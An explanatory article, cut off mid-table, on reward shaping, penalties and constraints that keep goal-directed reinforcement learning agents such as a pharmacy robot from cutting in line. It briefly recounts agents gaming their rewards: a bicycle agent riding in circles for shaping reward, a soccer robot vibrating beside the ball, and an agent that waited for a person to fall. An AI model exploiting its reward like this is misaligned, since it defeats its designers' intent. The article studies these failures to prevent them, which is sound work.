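# Fairness-Sensitive Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Agents

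## Why a goal-only reward favours cutting in line

Fairness-sensitive reward shaping is a family of reinforcement learning methods for getting an agent to reach its goal without treating people unfairly or hurting them on the way. Georgia Tech's *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), an announcement of work by computer scientists Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, gives the example of a robot sent to a pharmacy to fetch medicine as fast as possible. The robot could rob the pharmacy and run, deal politely with the pharmacists, or wait in line. If only speed and cost count, robbery is the best option. In a radio interview, Science Friday's *Storytelling Teaches Robots Right and Wrong* (2016), Riedl raised a milder worry, that robots could cut in line or insult people "quite unintentionally" because they optimise too hard.

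Cutting in line is a more useful case to study than robbery. Robbery is obviously wrong, and a shop can guard against it by locking its cabinets. Cutting in line is a small wrong that is often legal and saves time on every errand.

### The errand as a decision process

In the basic loop Barto describes in *Reinforcement Learning*, the agent receives a representation of its surroundings' current state at each time step and chooses an action. One step later it receives a reward, which is a single real number, and faces a new state. For the robot, a state might be "third in the queue" and an action might be "wait" or "step past the person in front".

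The formal version of this loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, gives it five parts:

- a set of states *S*: where the robot stands, who is ahead of it, whether it has the medicine;
- a set of actions *A*;
- transition probabilities *T*, the chance that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state (the process is "Markov" because this chance depends on the current state and action alone, and not on anything earlier);
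- a reward function *R*(*s*, *a*, *s'*), which assigns a number to taking action *a* in state *s* and landing in *s'*;
- a discount factor γ, which multiplies a reward by γ once more for every step the agent has to wait for it.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards, after any discounting, over one episode (one attempt at the task). The best policy has the highest expected return, and a learning algorithm searches for it by trial and error.

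Everwas' blog post *How to train a robot to be nice* (2016) describes a suitable reward for the errand: a large reward for obtaining the prescription and a small loss for each action. We call this the goal reward because completing the task is the only thing it rewards. In our example, the robot gains 20 for obtaining the medicine and loses 1 for each step, with no discounting (γ = 1). Cutting in takes 2 steps, for a return of 20 − 2 = 18. Waiting takes 8 steps, for a return of 20 − 8 = 12, so the goal reward favours cutting in by 6.

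The difference of 6 comes entirely from the six steps saved by cutting in line. Doubling the value of the medicine leaves that difference unchanged, because both routes collect it (38 against 32). Replacing the step penalty with discounting doesn't help much either. With γ = 0.9, medicine that arrives on the second step is worth 18, and medicine that arrives on the eighth is worth about 9.6. The two routes tie only if there is neither a step penalty nor discounting, and then the robot has no reason to hurry. The instruction "as fast as possible" tells the robot to value time, and queueing takes time, but neither route's total includes the other customers' time.

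### Shaping as an aid to learning

Designers have long added terms to the goal reward, originally to help agents learn when they rarely reach the goal by chance. A robot that starts by acting at random may wander for a very long time before it happens to get the medicine. Until then, it loses a point per step whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add a shaping term *F*, an extra reward or penalty for intermediate steps, and train the agent on *R* + *F*. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), sparse and delayed rewards are still a central obstacle.

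A badly designed shaping term can teach an agent the wrong behaviour. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) borrowed shaping from behavioural psychology to train an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent earned a reward whenever it headed towards the goal and lost nothing when it headed the other way. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting reward on the half of each lap that headed towards the goal and receiving no penalty on the other half. Some later accounts place the circles near the goal instead.

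Klassen reduces the case to a row of positions with the goal at the right-hand end. Each move loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. If every move to the right also earns a bonus of 3, a move right gains 2 points overall, while a move left still loses 1. Moving right and then left returns the bicycle to the same position with a net gain of 1 point, and repeating this often enough earns more than the 100 points for reaching the goal.

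*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) recounts a similar failure in a soccer robot. The designers rewarded the robot for touching the ball, and it learned to stand beside the ball and vibrate.

### The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the class of shaping terms that cannot go wrong like this. Assign to every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential. Then pay the agent for the change in potential:

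*F*(*s*, *a*, *s'*) = γΦ(*s'*) − Φ(*s*)

With a term of this form, the same policies are best under *R* + *F* as under *R*. If the states in Klassen's row of positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 from left to right, a move right still earns 2 points, but a move left now loses 4. Going back and forth therefore loses 2 points, the same as without shaping.

The proof starts from *Q*(*s*, *a*), the best expected return available to an agent that takes action *a* in state *s*. Subtracting Φ(*s*) from both sides of the equation that defines *Q* and rearranging gives the same equation for the shaped problem, so the shaped values are *Q*(*s*, *a*) − Φ(*s*). Because the subtracted term is the same for every action in a given state, the actions keep their order. A version of the identity holds for every policy, so nearly best policies stay nearly best too.

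The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy, which nobody knows in advance, so designers approximate it. In a test on a grid where each attempted move succeeded 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues roughly estimated the number of steps left as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and used the negative of that estimate as the potential.

Conversely, without further assumptions about the task, potential-based shaping is the only kind of additive term guaranteed not to produce a worse policy.

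### The same guarantee protects the queue-jumper

Suppose the pharmacy's designer tries to encourage courtesy with potential-based shaping. She assigns a potential of 0 to standing at the door, 1 to 7 to successive places in the queue, and −10 to standing at the counter after pushing in. The potential returns to 0 when the errand ends. Pushing in now immediately loses the agent 10, while each step in the queue gains it 1, so the shaping appears to give a strong incentive to wait.

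| | Cutting in (2 steps) | Waiting (8 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reward, summed | 18 | 12 |
| Shaping before the last step | −10 | +7 |
| Shaping on the last step | +10 | −7 |
| Return with shaping | 18 | 12 |

On the last step the robot gets its 10 points back. This happens with any potentials, because the potential of each state between the first and the last is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so only the two ends remain in the sum. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the general formula: over *T* steps, the shaped return is the original return plus γ^*T*Φ(end) − Φ(start). *PhysEDA* (2026), a paper on chip design, concludes that any two routes with the same start and end receive the same constant. With discounting, this is exact only if the routes are equally long or the final potential is zero. Both of the robot's routes start at the door and end with the errand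 done, so the gap of 6 remains whatever potentials the designer picks.

The robot will wait if its state records how it got served and "finished, having cut in" has a potential of −10. No later step cancels that loss, so cutting in returns 8 and waiting returns 12. However, the theorem no longer applies. According to *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023), the guarantee holds if the task goes on forever or if every episode ends at potential zero. An episode that ends at any other potential can change which policy is best. The −10 is therefore an ordinary penalty for cutting in, written as a potential.

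A term that stops queue-cutting therefore has to change the best policy, and the theorem doesn't cover terms that do. The theorem treats the goal reward as the definition of what the designer wants, but here the goal reward is itself at fault. Still, without the theorem, the designer has no assurance that her additions are free of side effects. Suppose she gives the robot 2 points for every step it stands politely in line. Each of those steps now earns a net 1 point, so the best policy is to wave other customers ahead until just before closing time. This is the same failure as in the bicycle example. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) gives a similar warning about reward code that language models write: a bonus given at every step can favour long episodes or a delayed finish, and even a bonus given once can change which route the agent prefers.

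Potential-based terms do affect behaviour while the agent is still learning, which matters for a robot that learns among real customers. The robot incurs the loss of 10 before it discovers the refund, so it may well wait its turn for a while. The effect can also be harmful. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) studies an agent that must cross a grid containing lava, with a potential that rises from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. The paper points out that the guarantee covers the whole episode, not single steps. Dying also ends the episode at potential zero, so halfway across, a step into the lava earns about +0.5 from shaping, while the best step towards the goal earns only about +0.12. The paper therefore predicts more deaths early in training, even though the shaping term provably leaves the best policy unchanged.

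### Unfair procedure, unfair outcome, harm

"Fair and harmless" covers three demands, and one errand can meet any of them while failing the others.

Procedural fairness concerns how a result comes about, such as whether people are served in order of arrival. A robot that cuts in line violates it even if everyone still gets the right medicine ten minutes later. Outcome fairness concerns who ends up with how much. A robot that waits its turn but buys the last six boxes when its owner needs one has followed the procedure and left the people behind it with nothing. Harm is making someone worse off than they would otherwise have been, and it can happen without any unfairness. For example, a robot that waits in line and buys one box can still harm someone by rolling over their foot on the way out.

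The three also require different information in a reward function. Since *R*(*s*, *a*, *s'*) depends only on the current transition, a term for procedural fairness works only if the state records who arrived when. A designer can often identify an unfair outcome from the final state. To identify harm, she must compare what the robot did with a baseline state of affairs, and reasonable baselines lead to different conclusions. For example, whether the robot harmed a customer by joining the queue and lengthening their wait depends on the baseline she chooses.

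Researchers have given these demands unequal attention. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, a systematic review by Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), found only one family of test cases that has caught on. These cases test outcome fairness through the equitable sharing of resources among several agents, from foraging games to the distribution of water between communities. A series of papers by one team comes closer to addressing harm, with a "public civility game" in which rubbish blocks an agent's way and the agent must learn to carry it to a bin instead of throwing it at the others. None of the families of examples that the review names is about waiting one's turn.

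### Four views

There are four main ways to deal with the gap of 6. One is to subtract a penalty for unfair and harmful acts from the reward, large enough that those acts no longer increase the agent's total. Another is to forbid such acts with side constraints, which apply no matter how much goal reward the agent would gain by breaking them. A third is to have the agent learn acceptable conduct from people, as Riedl and Harrison's Quixote system does from stories. The last is to include the effects on other people, such as the rest of the queue, in the agent's own objective.

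Vishwanath and colleagues' review gives a rough idea of how common each approach was by January 2024, when their search ended. They selected 62 papers from 605 search results, though another passage of the article gives the number as 48. Their tables list 22 papers that modify the reward function and 8 that modify the policy. By technique, 13 papers use multi-objective reinforcement learning, which typically has an ethical reward alongside the task reward and is the closest match to pricing. Seven use inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent infers a reward from human demonstrations, and 3 use constrained or safe reinforcement learning. The tables have no row for counting the effects on others, but Vishwanath and colleagues note a trend towards defining ethical behaviour as whatever benefits the group. These categories fit the four views only loosely, and some papers appear in more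 than one row.

Popularity is weak evidence of merit here. The review found that research teams seldom shared a test environment and generally compared their methods with agents that had no ethical component, a test that even the worst of the four methods could pass.

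## First view: put a price on unfair and harmful acts

The most direct way to close the gap of 6 is to charge the robot for cutting in. The designer writes a second reward that registers violations and adds it to the goal reward with a weight *w*:

*r* = *r*_goal + *w* · *r*_ethics

If *r*_ethics is −1 whenever the robot cuts in and 0 otherwise, *w* is a fixed penalty in points. A weight of 10 gives the same returns as the 10-point loss worked out earlier, 8 for cutting in and 12 for waiting. In this queue, any weight above 6 makes waiting score higher than cutting in. Some of the papers that Vishwanath and colleagues reviewed also penalise unethical behaviour without rewarding ethical behaviour.

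### The case for a price

The task reward plus the penalties for unfair and harmful acts is still a single number per step, so any algorithm that can learn the errand can also learn it with the penalties. The designer changes only the reward.

A penalty also makes the trade-off explicit, so people can argue about it. With a step cost of 1, a penalty of 10 makes one act of queue-cutting worth ten steps of the robot's time, and anyone who thinks that is too low can propose a higher figure. But the penalty's effect depends on the scale of the other rewards. If the designer doubles the step cost to 2 and leaves the penalty at 10, waiting returns 4, cutting in returns 6, and the robot cuts in again. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, met the same difficulty when they combined several moral theories into one reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning can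 maximise the weighted sum, but the result is "scale-sensitive", and they doubt that utilitarianism and rule-based ethics share a scale. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the trade-offs more open than a weighted sum does by keeping the rewards separate as a vector and comparing the available trade-offs before anyone chooses one.

The third attraction is that a penalty allows exceptions. Suppose the medicine is for someone with a severe allergic reaction, so that getting it is worth 100 and each step of delay subtracts 5. The robot would score 60 by waiting and 80 by cutting in, even after the penalty of 10, and most people in the queue would probably agree that it should cut in. A rule with no exceptions would make it wait. Dargasz (2025) notes in a master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, that philosophers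 call this failing "fanaticism", meaning a refusal to break a moral rule even to prevent a catastrophe.

Her experiments give some evidence for weighing duties rather than ranking them. In her simulation, a robot delivers a package across a narrow bridge. It can push people off the bridge by colliding with them, and other people fall into the water and drown unless the robot pulls them out. One agent followed a fixed ranking of duties that put rescue above not pushing. In 1,000 test episodes, it pushed someone off the bridge 44 times on its way to a rescue. A second agent, trained on a weighted sum, pushed nobody and made a rescue in all 874 episodes that needed one. It had learned that it could wait a step for the bridge to clear and still arrive in time.

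That comparison makes the weighted agent look somewhat better than it is. In this version of the world, people fell into the water at a fixed spot and drowned on a fixed schedule. The weighted agent had learned the spot so well that it sometimes went there and waited for the person to fall. Dargasz treats this as overfitting, and an agent that didn't know the schedule could not have judged so precisely how long it could wait.

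### Finding the smallest sufficient weight

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021) proves that a large enough *w* exists whenever ethical conduct is possible, and gives an algorithm for calculating it. The procedure, called ethical embedding, assumes that somebody has already written down correct ethical rewards, and only combines them with the goal reward.

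The method starts from three separate reward functions. *R*₀ is the goal reward. *R*_N is zero or negative and penalises breaches of norms. *R*_E is zero or positive and rewards praiseworthy acts. Keeping the last two apart matters for the definition of success, since otherwise an agent could make up for breaking norms by piling up good deeds. A policy counts as ethical only if it achieves the highest possible expected total on *R*_N and also on *R*_E. It is ethical-optimal if, in addition, no other ethical policy has a higher goal return. The designer then needs a weight *w* such that every best policy under

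*R*₀ + *w*(*R*_N + *R*_E)

is ethical-optimal.

The proof that such a weight exists assumes only that there is at least one ethical policy. A finite decision problem has finitely many deterministic policies (policies that always choose the same action in the same state). Each unethical policy scores lower on the ethical rewards than an ethical policy does, so a large enough weight makes it the worse choice overall. If the designer uses the largest weight that any unethical policy requires, no unethical policy can be best. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) states the same result for a single ethical reward, and *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to several moral values at once.

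To find the actual number, the algorithm takes three steps:

1. It computes the relevant part of the convex hull. Picture every policy as a point on a chart, with its goal return on one axis and its ethical return on the other. As *w* rises from zero, the title of best policy passes from one point to another along the outer edge of the cloud. That edge is the convex hull. No weight ever makes a policy inside it the best one, so the algorithm can ignore the interior.
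2. It picks out the policies on the hull that have the highest ethical return. These are the ethical-optimal ones.
3. It looks for a weight at which they beat every other policy on the hull, from every state.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tried this on a one-learner version of the public civility game, the test case with rubbish in the agent's way. The agent earns 20 at its destination and loses 1 for every step elsewhere. It earns an ethical reward of 10 for pushing the rubbish into the bin and loses 10 for throwing it at the other agent. Three policies make up the hull, with these values from the starting state:

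| Policy | Goal return | Norm penalties | Praise | Best when *w* is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the rubbish at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| Harm nobody, but ignore the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Put the rubbish in the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

The thresholds follow from the table. At *w* = 0.24, the first policy's total is 4.67 − 2.4 = 2.27, which ties with the second. At *w* = 0.7, the third policy's total is 0.59 + 0.7 × 2.4 = 2.27, which also ties with the second. A weight of 0.71 is therefore enough. With a weight just above the threshold, an agent using Q-learning, a standard algorithm, learned to bin the rubbish on the way to its destination. The example is tiny, and the other agent's behaviour never changes, so it illustrates the theorem more than it tests the method.

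### A weight for the start and a weight for everywhere

The third step requires a weight that works from every state, but the 0.7 in the civility game covers only the starting state. In her bridge world, Dargasz found that the smallest sufficient weight was 0.53 for the starting state alone and 3.56, nearly seven times as much, for every state.

The higher figure comes from a single kind of situation, in which the robot is one step from its delivery point, someone is in the water behind it, and ethical conduct requires it to turn back. Discounting helps explain why turning back reduces the robot's reward so much. Suppose delivery is worth 1, each step of delay multiplies that by 0.9, and a rescue takes ten steps. If the robot is about to deliver, the rescue reduces the value of the delivery from 1 to 0.35, a loss of 0.65. If it is ten steps further back, the loss is only 0.23, from 0.35 to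 0.12.

A robot that starts in the usual place and follows the best policy may never reach a state that requires a larger weight, in which case 0.53 is enough. But a learning error can put it in such a state, and so can an operator who sets it down halfway through a delivery. At 0.53, the best policy from there is to deliver the package and leave the person in the water. The designer would not see this problem by watching normal runs. A pharmacy robot has the same weakness if its designer sets the penalty based on a robot at the door and the robot later ends up beside the counter with a long queue behind it.

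Even the figure of 3.56 depends on an estimate. The bridge world has too many states to list by hand, so Dargasz sampled them through random starting positions and random moves, and assumed that the sample was complete. She also trained her weighted agent at 3.45, slightly below the calculated minimum, so the theorem does not guarantee the agent's clean record in testing.

### One penalty, several queues

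In the pharmacy example, a penalty *w* that is large enough to prevent cutting in when the queue is short can be too small when the queue is longer. If the queue takes *n* steps, waiting returns 20 − *n* and cutting in returns 18 − *w*. Waiting is better only if *w* is greater than *n* − 2, the number of steps that cutting in saves. Suppose the robot can also leave at the door, for a return of 0.

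| Queue | Penalty | Wait | Cut in | Leave | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 steps | 10 | 12 | 8 | 0 | wait |
| 15 steps | 10 | 5 | 8 | 0 | cut in |
| 15 steps | 20 | 5 | −2 | 0 | wait |
| 25 steps | 20 | −5 | −2 | 0 | leave |

A penalty of 10 stops the robot from cutting in on a quiet morning, but not at lunchtime. Raising it to 20 makes the robot wait in the 15-step queue, but in the 25-step queue it goes home without the medicine. A larger penalty won't help, because the penalty affects only the return from cutting in, and waiting still returns −5. If the designer instead keeps the penalty at 20 and raises the value of the medicine to 30, waiting returns 5 but cutting in returns 8, so the robot cuts in. To make waiting the best option, she has to raise both numbers, for example the medicine's value to 30 and the penalty to 24.

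Leaving empty-handed doesn't violate the guarantee of ethical embedding. The robot has wronged nobody, and of the policies that wrong nobody, leaving has the highest goal return. The robot has done what the rewards specify, since the total penalty for 25 steps is larger than the reward for the medicine. The mistake is in the goal reward, and it can't be detected with a theorem about the ethical weight.

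The robot's behaviour also changes at an odd point. With a penalty of 10, it waits in an 11-step queue and cuts in a 13-step one, although the people ahead of it have the same claim to their places in both. Dargasz makes this objection to weighted rewards in general. In her example, a small rise in the chance of drowning, from 0.10 to 0.11 per step, could change an agent's choice between waiting and pushing without any moral reason. Defenders of this view can answer that any policy with exceptions has to draw a line somewhere, and that a known penalty at least lets the designer work out where it falls. Dargasz allows that a morally significant threshold might exist, but objects that designers usually set the threshold by accident.

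The same arithmetic holds in a much larger world. In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) trained agents in Craftax, a survival game with procedurally generated levels. In one test, killing a harmless animal such as a cow counted as a violation. Animals are easy food, but agents can also survive by growing plants. Without a penalty, agents killed at least one animal in 95% of episodes and scored 37.1 on average. With a penalty of 10 per violation, the share of episodes with a killing fell to 1% and the average score fell to 31.8.

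They then cut the penalty to a tenth, or 1 point per violation, and agents killed in 76% of episodes. Singh and colleagues estimated that a kill was worth about 2.5 points of game score, so agents kept most of the gain after a 1-point penalty. The successful penalty of 10 points was four times the value of a kill. Every method they tried, not just penalties, lost 5 to 6 points when it brought violations close to zero. The study supports using penalties where violations have a modest and fairly stable value, though it covers only one game, with three training runs per setting.

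### Scaling the penalty to the temptation

Supporters of pricing have a natural reply to the lunchtime queue: charge more when there is more to gain. The designer could charge 1.5 points for every step that cutting in saves. The penalty is then 9 in the 8-step queue, 19.5 in the 15-step queue and 34.5 in the 25-step queue, and cutting in is always worse than waiting. (In the longest queue the robot still leaves, for the reason given above.)

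To set such a penalty, the designer must know how long the robot would have waited if it had not cut in. She can't observe this, so she needs a model of how fast the queue moves. She must also know every other way the robot could save time, what each is worth in units of the goal reward, and how reliably the detector catches violations. If the detector misses half of all violations, the expected penalty is halved, so she must double the penalty for each one it catches.

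Ethical embedding automates much of this calculation, but only if the designer can already describe the world in full. When Dargasz moved the dangerous spot from the shore to a bridge, the required weight rose from 1.95 to 2.2. In another layout, moving a stationary person from the left bridge to the right one raised it from 1.95 to 2.49. Over 1,000 episodes of the right-hand version, an agent trained on the left-hand version pushed people off the bridge 195 times and reached its goal only 477 times. Retraining with the new weight brought the pushes back to zero, but the layout changed along with the weight, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the weight. On a 9 × 9 map with three bridges and four people, the calculation did not finish within her two-hour limit.

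A designer who can't calculate the minimum penalty can set a higher one. The theorem sets no upper limit, and the Craftax results suggest that a rough estimate with a wide margin can work well. A single penalty of 60 would stop the robot from cutting into any queue of up to 61 steps. But it would also keep the robot waiting while the patient with the allergic reaction got worse, because cutting in would now return only 30, compared with 60 for waiting.

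The guarantee therefore conflicts with allowing exceptions. Dargasz shows this with a case in which the person in the water can't get out but is in no danger of drowning. The robot can go straight to the rescue or take a slightly longer route that passes its delivery point. Many people would accept the detour. With a weight of 2.39, calculated to make every best policy ethical, the agent took the direct route. The designer could let it make the delivery on the way only by lowering the weight and giving up the guarantee.

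## Second view: forbid them with side constraints

A side constraint removes the forbidden acts from the robot's options, whereas a penalty lets the robot trade unfairness for time at a set rate. The robot then does as well as it can with the options that remain. The term "side constraint" comes from political philosophy. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) distinguishes moral constraints, which limit what a person may do to others, from moral goals, which a person tries to bring about. Respect for rights can be treated as either one, and the two readings sometimes require opposite acts.

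### One cut in line to prevent two

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* illustrates the difference with a case in which A can stop W from killing X, Y and Z only by killing B. If A's goal is to minimize killings, A should kill B. Under a side constraint, A may not, because the constraint applies to what A does, regardless of what W goes on to do.

The pharmacy has a milder version. Two customers are about to cut in line through a gap beside the counter, and the robot can block them both only by cutting in first. Suppose the designer subtracts 10 points for every cut in the shop, whoever makes it. Cutting in then returns 18 − 10 = 8 and waiting returns 12 − 20 = −8 (ignoring any extra delay), so the robot cuts in. If she subtracts points only for the robot's own cuts, cutting in still returns 8 but waiting returns 12, so the robot waits. This side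 constraint requires the detector to identify who cut in, which is harder than detecting that someone did.

Nozick argues for constraints on the grounds that people lead separate lives. Someone who accepts pain now for a larger benefit later gets the benefit herself, but if she suffers so that others can gain, their gain doesn't compensate her. The encyclopedia article describes this argument as suggestive but not compelling, since a utilitarian can reply that harms and benefits add up across people just as they do within one life. It also points out that Nozick never explains why rights should always outweigh well-being, except perhaps where respecting them would lead to "catastrophic moral horror", a possibility he raises in a footnote.

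In another chapter, Nozick allows some violations if the violator compensates the victim. The robot's 10-point penalty doesn't meet this condition, because the points don't go to anyone in the queue.

### The constrained MDP

To build a constraint into the decision process, the designer adds a second signal, a cost *c*(*s*, *a*), and keeps it out of the reward. Here the cost is 1 when the robot cuts in and 0 otherwise. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, give the standard form of the resulting problem, the constrained MDP:

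maximise E[Σ γ^*t* *r*(*s_t*, *a_t*)] subject to E[Σ *c*(*s_t*, *a_t*)] ≤ *d*

In words, the problem is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those that commit at most *d* violations per episode on average. The designer no longer has to decide how many points a cut in line is worth, only how often one may happen, which is easier for a pharmacist to answer.

The usual way of solving the problem brings a price back in, as a number that the algorithm adjusts for itself. This is the Lagrange multiplier λ, which is never negative. The agent maximises

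E[return] − λ(E[violations] − *d*)

while the algorithm moves λ in whichever direction lowers this total. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, explain why this enforces the limit. If a policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, and raising λ without end drives the total to minus infinity. If a policy stays within the limit, the lowest total comes from setting λ to zero, which leaves the policy's return as it was. The policy that does best against the least favourable λ is therefore the best policy within the limit.

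In practice the algorithm adjusts λ a little after each batch of episodes:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(*Ĉ* − *d*))

*Ĉ* is the average number of violations per episode in the latest batch, and η is a step size. The penalty rises while *Ĉ* is above *d* and falls while it is below.

This example uses the 8-step queue with *d* = 0.1 and η = 1, starts λ at 0, and assumes the robot always adopts the best policy for the current λ. At first the robot cuts in on every visit, so *Ĉ* = 1 and λ rises by 0.9 per batch. After seven batches λ is 6.3, more than the 6 points the robot gains by cutting in, so it starts to wait. *Ĉ* is now 0, and λ falls by 0.1 per batch. Four batches later λ reaches 5.9, and the robot cuts in for one batch, which raises λ to 6.8. It then waits for nine batches while λ falls back to 5.9, and the cycle repeats.

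The constraint limits queue-cutting but doesn't forbid it, so the robot ends up cutting in during one batch out of ten. A smoother algorithm would settle at λ = 6, where the two routes tie, and cut in with probability 0.1 on each visit. Either way the average return is 0.1 × 18 + 0.9 × 12 = 12.6. No policy within the limit does better, because each extra cut would gain 6 points but the robot already cuts in as often as the limit allows.

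The multiplier has one clear advantage over a fixed penalty. In the 15-step queue, where a penalty of 10 was too low, the multiplier would rise to 13 without anyone measuring the queue. But it can't fix the goal reward. In the 25-step queue, waiting still returns −5, so the robot goes home without the medicine on nine visits out of ten and cuts in on the tenth.

### Where the average hides the violations

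Now suppose that half of the robot's visits meet the 8-step queue and half meet the 15-step queue, and that a single limit of 0.1 applies across all visits. Cutting in gains 6 points in the short morning queue and 13 in the long lunchtime queue, so the best policy uses the whole allowance at lunchtime. The robot never cuts in during the morning and cuts in on one lunchtime visit out of five, so it stays within the limit but cuts in only when the most people are waiting.

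Sootla and colleagues observed this kind of behaviour in a simulated double pendulum, which they designed so that doing the task well tended to use up the safety budget. Two standard constrained algorithms met the limit on average by favouring the task from some starting positions and safety from others. In some episodes they behaved much like an agent trained with no constraint. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) makes the same objection using the example of a car, which must keep a safe distance from other traffic at every moment, not just on average.

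Setting *d* = 0 removes the ration. Costs are never negative, so the average is zero only if the robot has no chance of cutting in on any visit. However, λ can then never fall, because *Ĉ* − 0 is never negative. Suppose the detector raises a false alarm on 1% of the visits on which the robot queues properly. The average cost then stays above zero even if the robot always queues properly, so λ keeps rising until the robot does best by never going to the pharmacy. Yu and colleagues cap the multiplier because it goes to infinity wherever no policy can satisfy the constraint. A designer with an imperfect detector therefore has a practical reason to set *d* slightly above zero, which brings back the ration.

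### A budget for each episode

Sootla and colleagues' own method, Sauté RL (from "safety augmented"), applies the limit within every episode. The agent starts with a budget *z* = *d* and subtracts the cost of each violation as it happens. The full version can also discount later costs. The remaining budget becomes part of the state. The agent receives its normal reward while *z* is zero or more, but the outcome is infinitely bad once *z* is negative. A policy with any chance of exceeding the budget is therefore infinitely bad in expectation. If at least one policy avoids this, the best policy stays within the budget with probability one.

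A single cut in line exceeds a budget of 0.1 per visit, so the robot always waits and earns 12 instead of 12.6. A budget of 1 would allow one cut per errand, and on an errand with two queues the robot would use it in the longer one. A per-episode budget therefore forbids violations outright only if a single violation would exceed it.

The agent must see *z*, because what it may do next depends on what it has already done. Jiang and colleagues note that a policy that ignores its history may not even satisfy such a limit. When Sootla and colleagues removed the budget from the state in the double pendulum test, the agent left part of its budget unused and did much worse at the task.

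A program can't train on an infinite penalty, so the working version uses a large finite one. In the double pendulum, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes that overspent, but raising it to 10,000 or more increased the number again, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems. In a harder test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal while avoiding a danger zone, and a few episodes still overspent. The standard constrained algorithms overspent regularly, although they did better at the task on average. The probability-one guarantee therefore applies to the ideal problem, and a trained agent only approximates it.

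Jiang and colleagues, who also keep a running total of costs in the state, calculate a finite penalty guaranteed to be large enough to keep the agent within the average limit. The penalty is roughly the return the agent gives up by obeying the limit in every episode, divided by the slack left under the limit. In the 8-step queue that is 6 ÷ 0.1 = 60, ten times what this queue requires. With a limit of zero there is no slack, so the formula gives no finite penalty.

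Both methods work without a model of the shop, but they need a detector that reports every violation as it happens. The agent still learns about its budget by exceeding it in training.

### Ranking the objectives

Another way to keep goal reward from outweighing violations is never to add the two together. Lexicographic ordering compares actions by expected violations first and uses expected return only to break ties. The agent learns separate estimates of future violations and future return for each action. Doubling the per-step penalty was enough to make the robot cut in despite the fixed penalty of 10, but under lexicographic ordering it has no effect on whether the robot cuts in.

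But exact ties are rare. If crossing the shop carries a 0.001 chance of bumping into someone and standing at the door carries none, the robot never leaves the door. Designers therefore add a threshold. With a threshold of 0.01 expected violations, the two actions count as equally safe, so the robot goes in and fetches the medicine. Cutting in is a certain violation, so the robot waits its turn. Even with a threshold of 0.1, applied to each action separately, the robot waits its turn on every visit, whereas with the same number in the constrained MDP it could cut in on one visit out of ten.

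This method needs no model either, but its protection is only as good as the agent's estimate of future violations. The agent learns that estimate from the detector's reports, so it must commit some violations first.

### Blocking an action before the agent takes it

A shield works independently of what the agent has learned. The designer writes the rule in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, such as "the robot does not reach the counter until everyone ahead of it has left". *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) describes how an algorithm converts the rule into a shield before the agent starts work, and how the shield then keeps the agent out of unsafe states.

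The shield sometimes has to block an action that is harmless in itself. If a narrow aisle comes out at the counter, ahead of the queue, and the robot can't turn round in it, the shield has to stop the robot at the aisle's entrance. Predicting this requires a model of the shop and everything in it that matters to the rule. If the model is accurate, the robot obeys the rule from its first day of training, while it is still acting at random. But if the model leaves out a customer who has sat down but kept her place in the queue, the shield will let the robot go ahead of her.

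### The normative supervisor

Rules about conduct often have exceptions and sometimes conflict. Neufeld and colleagues built a "normative supervisor" to handle both. It uses defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligation, prohibition and permission in which a rule holds unless another rule overrides it. At every step, the supervisor translates the current state, the available actions and the written norms into this logic, and a theorem prover works out which actions the norms forbid. The supervisor removes those actions, and the agent's policy picks the best remaining one.

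For the pharmacy, the designer could write "do not cut in" and add "a medical emergency permits cutting in". This exception gives supporters of constraints a good answer to the charge of fanaticism, because the robot would cut in for the patient with the allergic reaction and wait its turn for everyone else. An emergency would change its behaviour, but a queue growing from 11 steps to 13 would not. But the designer has to think of the exception beforehand, and the robot has to recognise an emergency.

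Neufeld and colleagues tested the supervisor on the video game Pac-Man. The player gets 10 points for each food pellet and 200 for eating a ghost after a "power pellet" makes the ghosts vulnerable. The researchers trained an agent that hunted ghosts, then used the supervisor to forbid hunting. Each row below covers 1,000 games.

| Norms enforced | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
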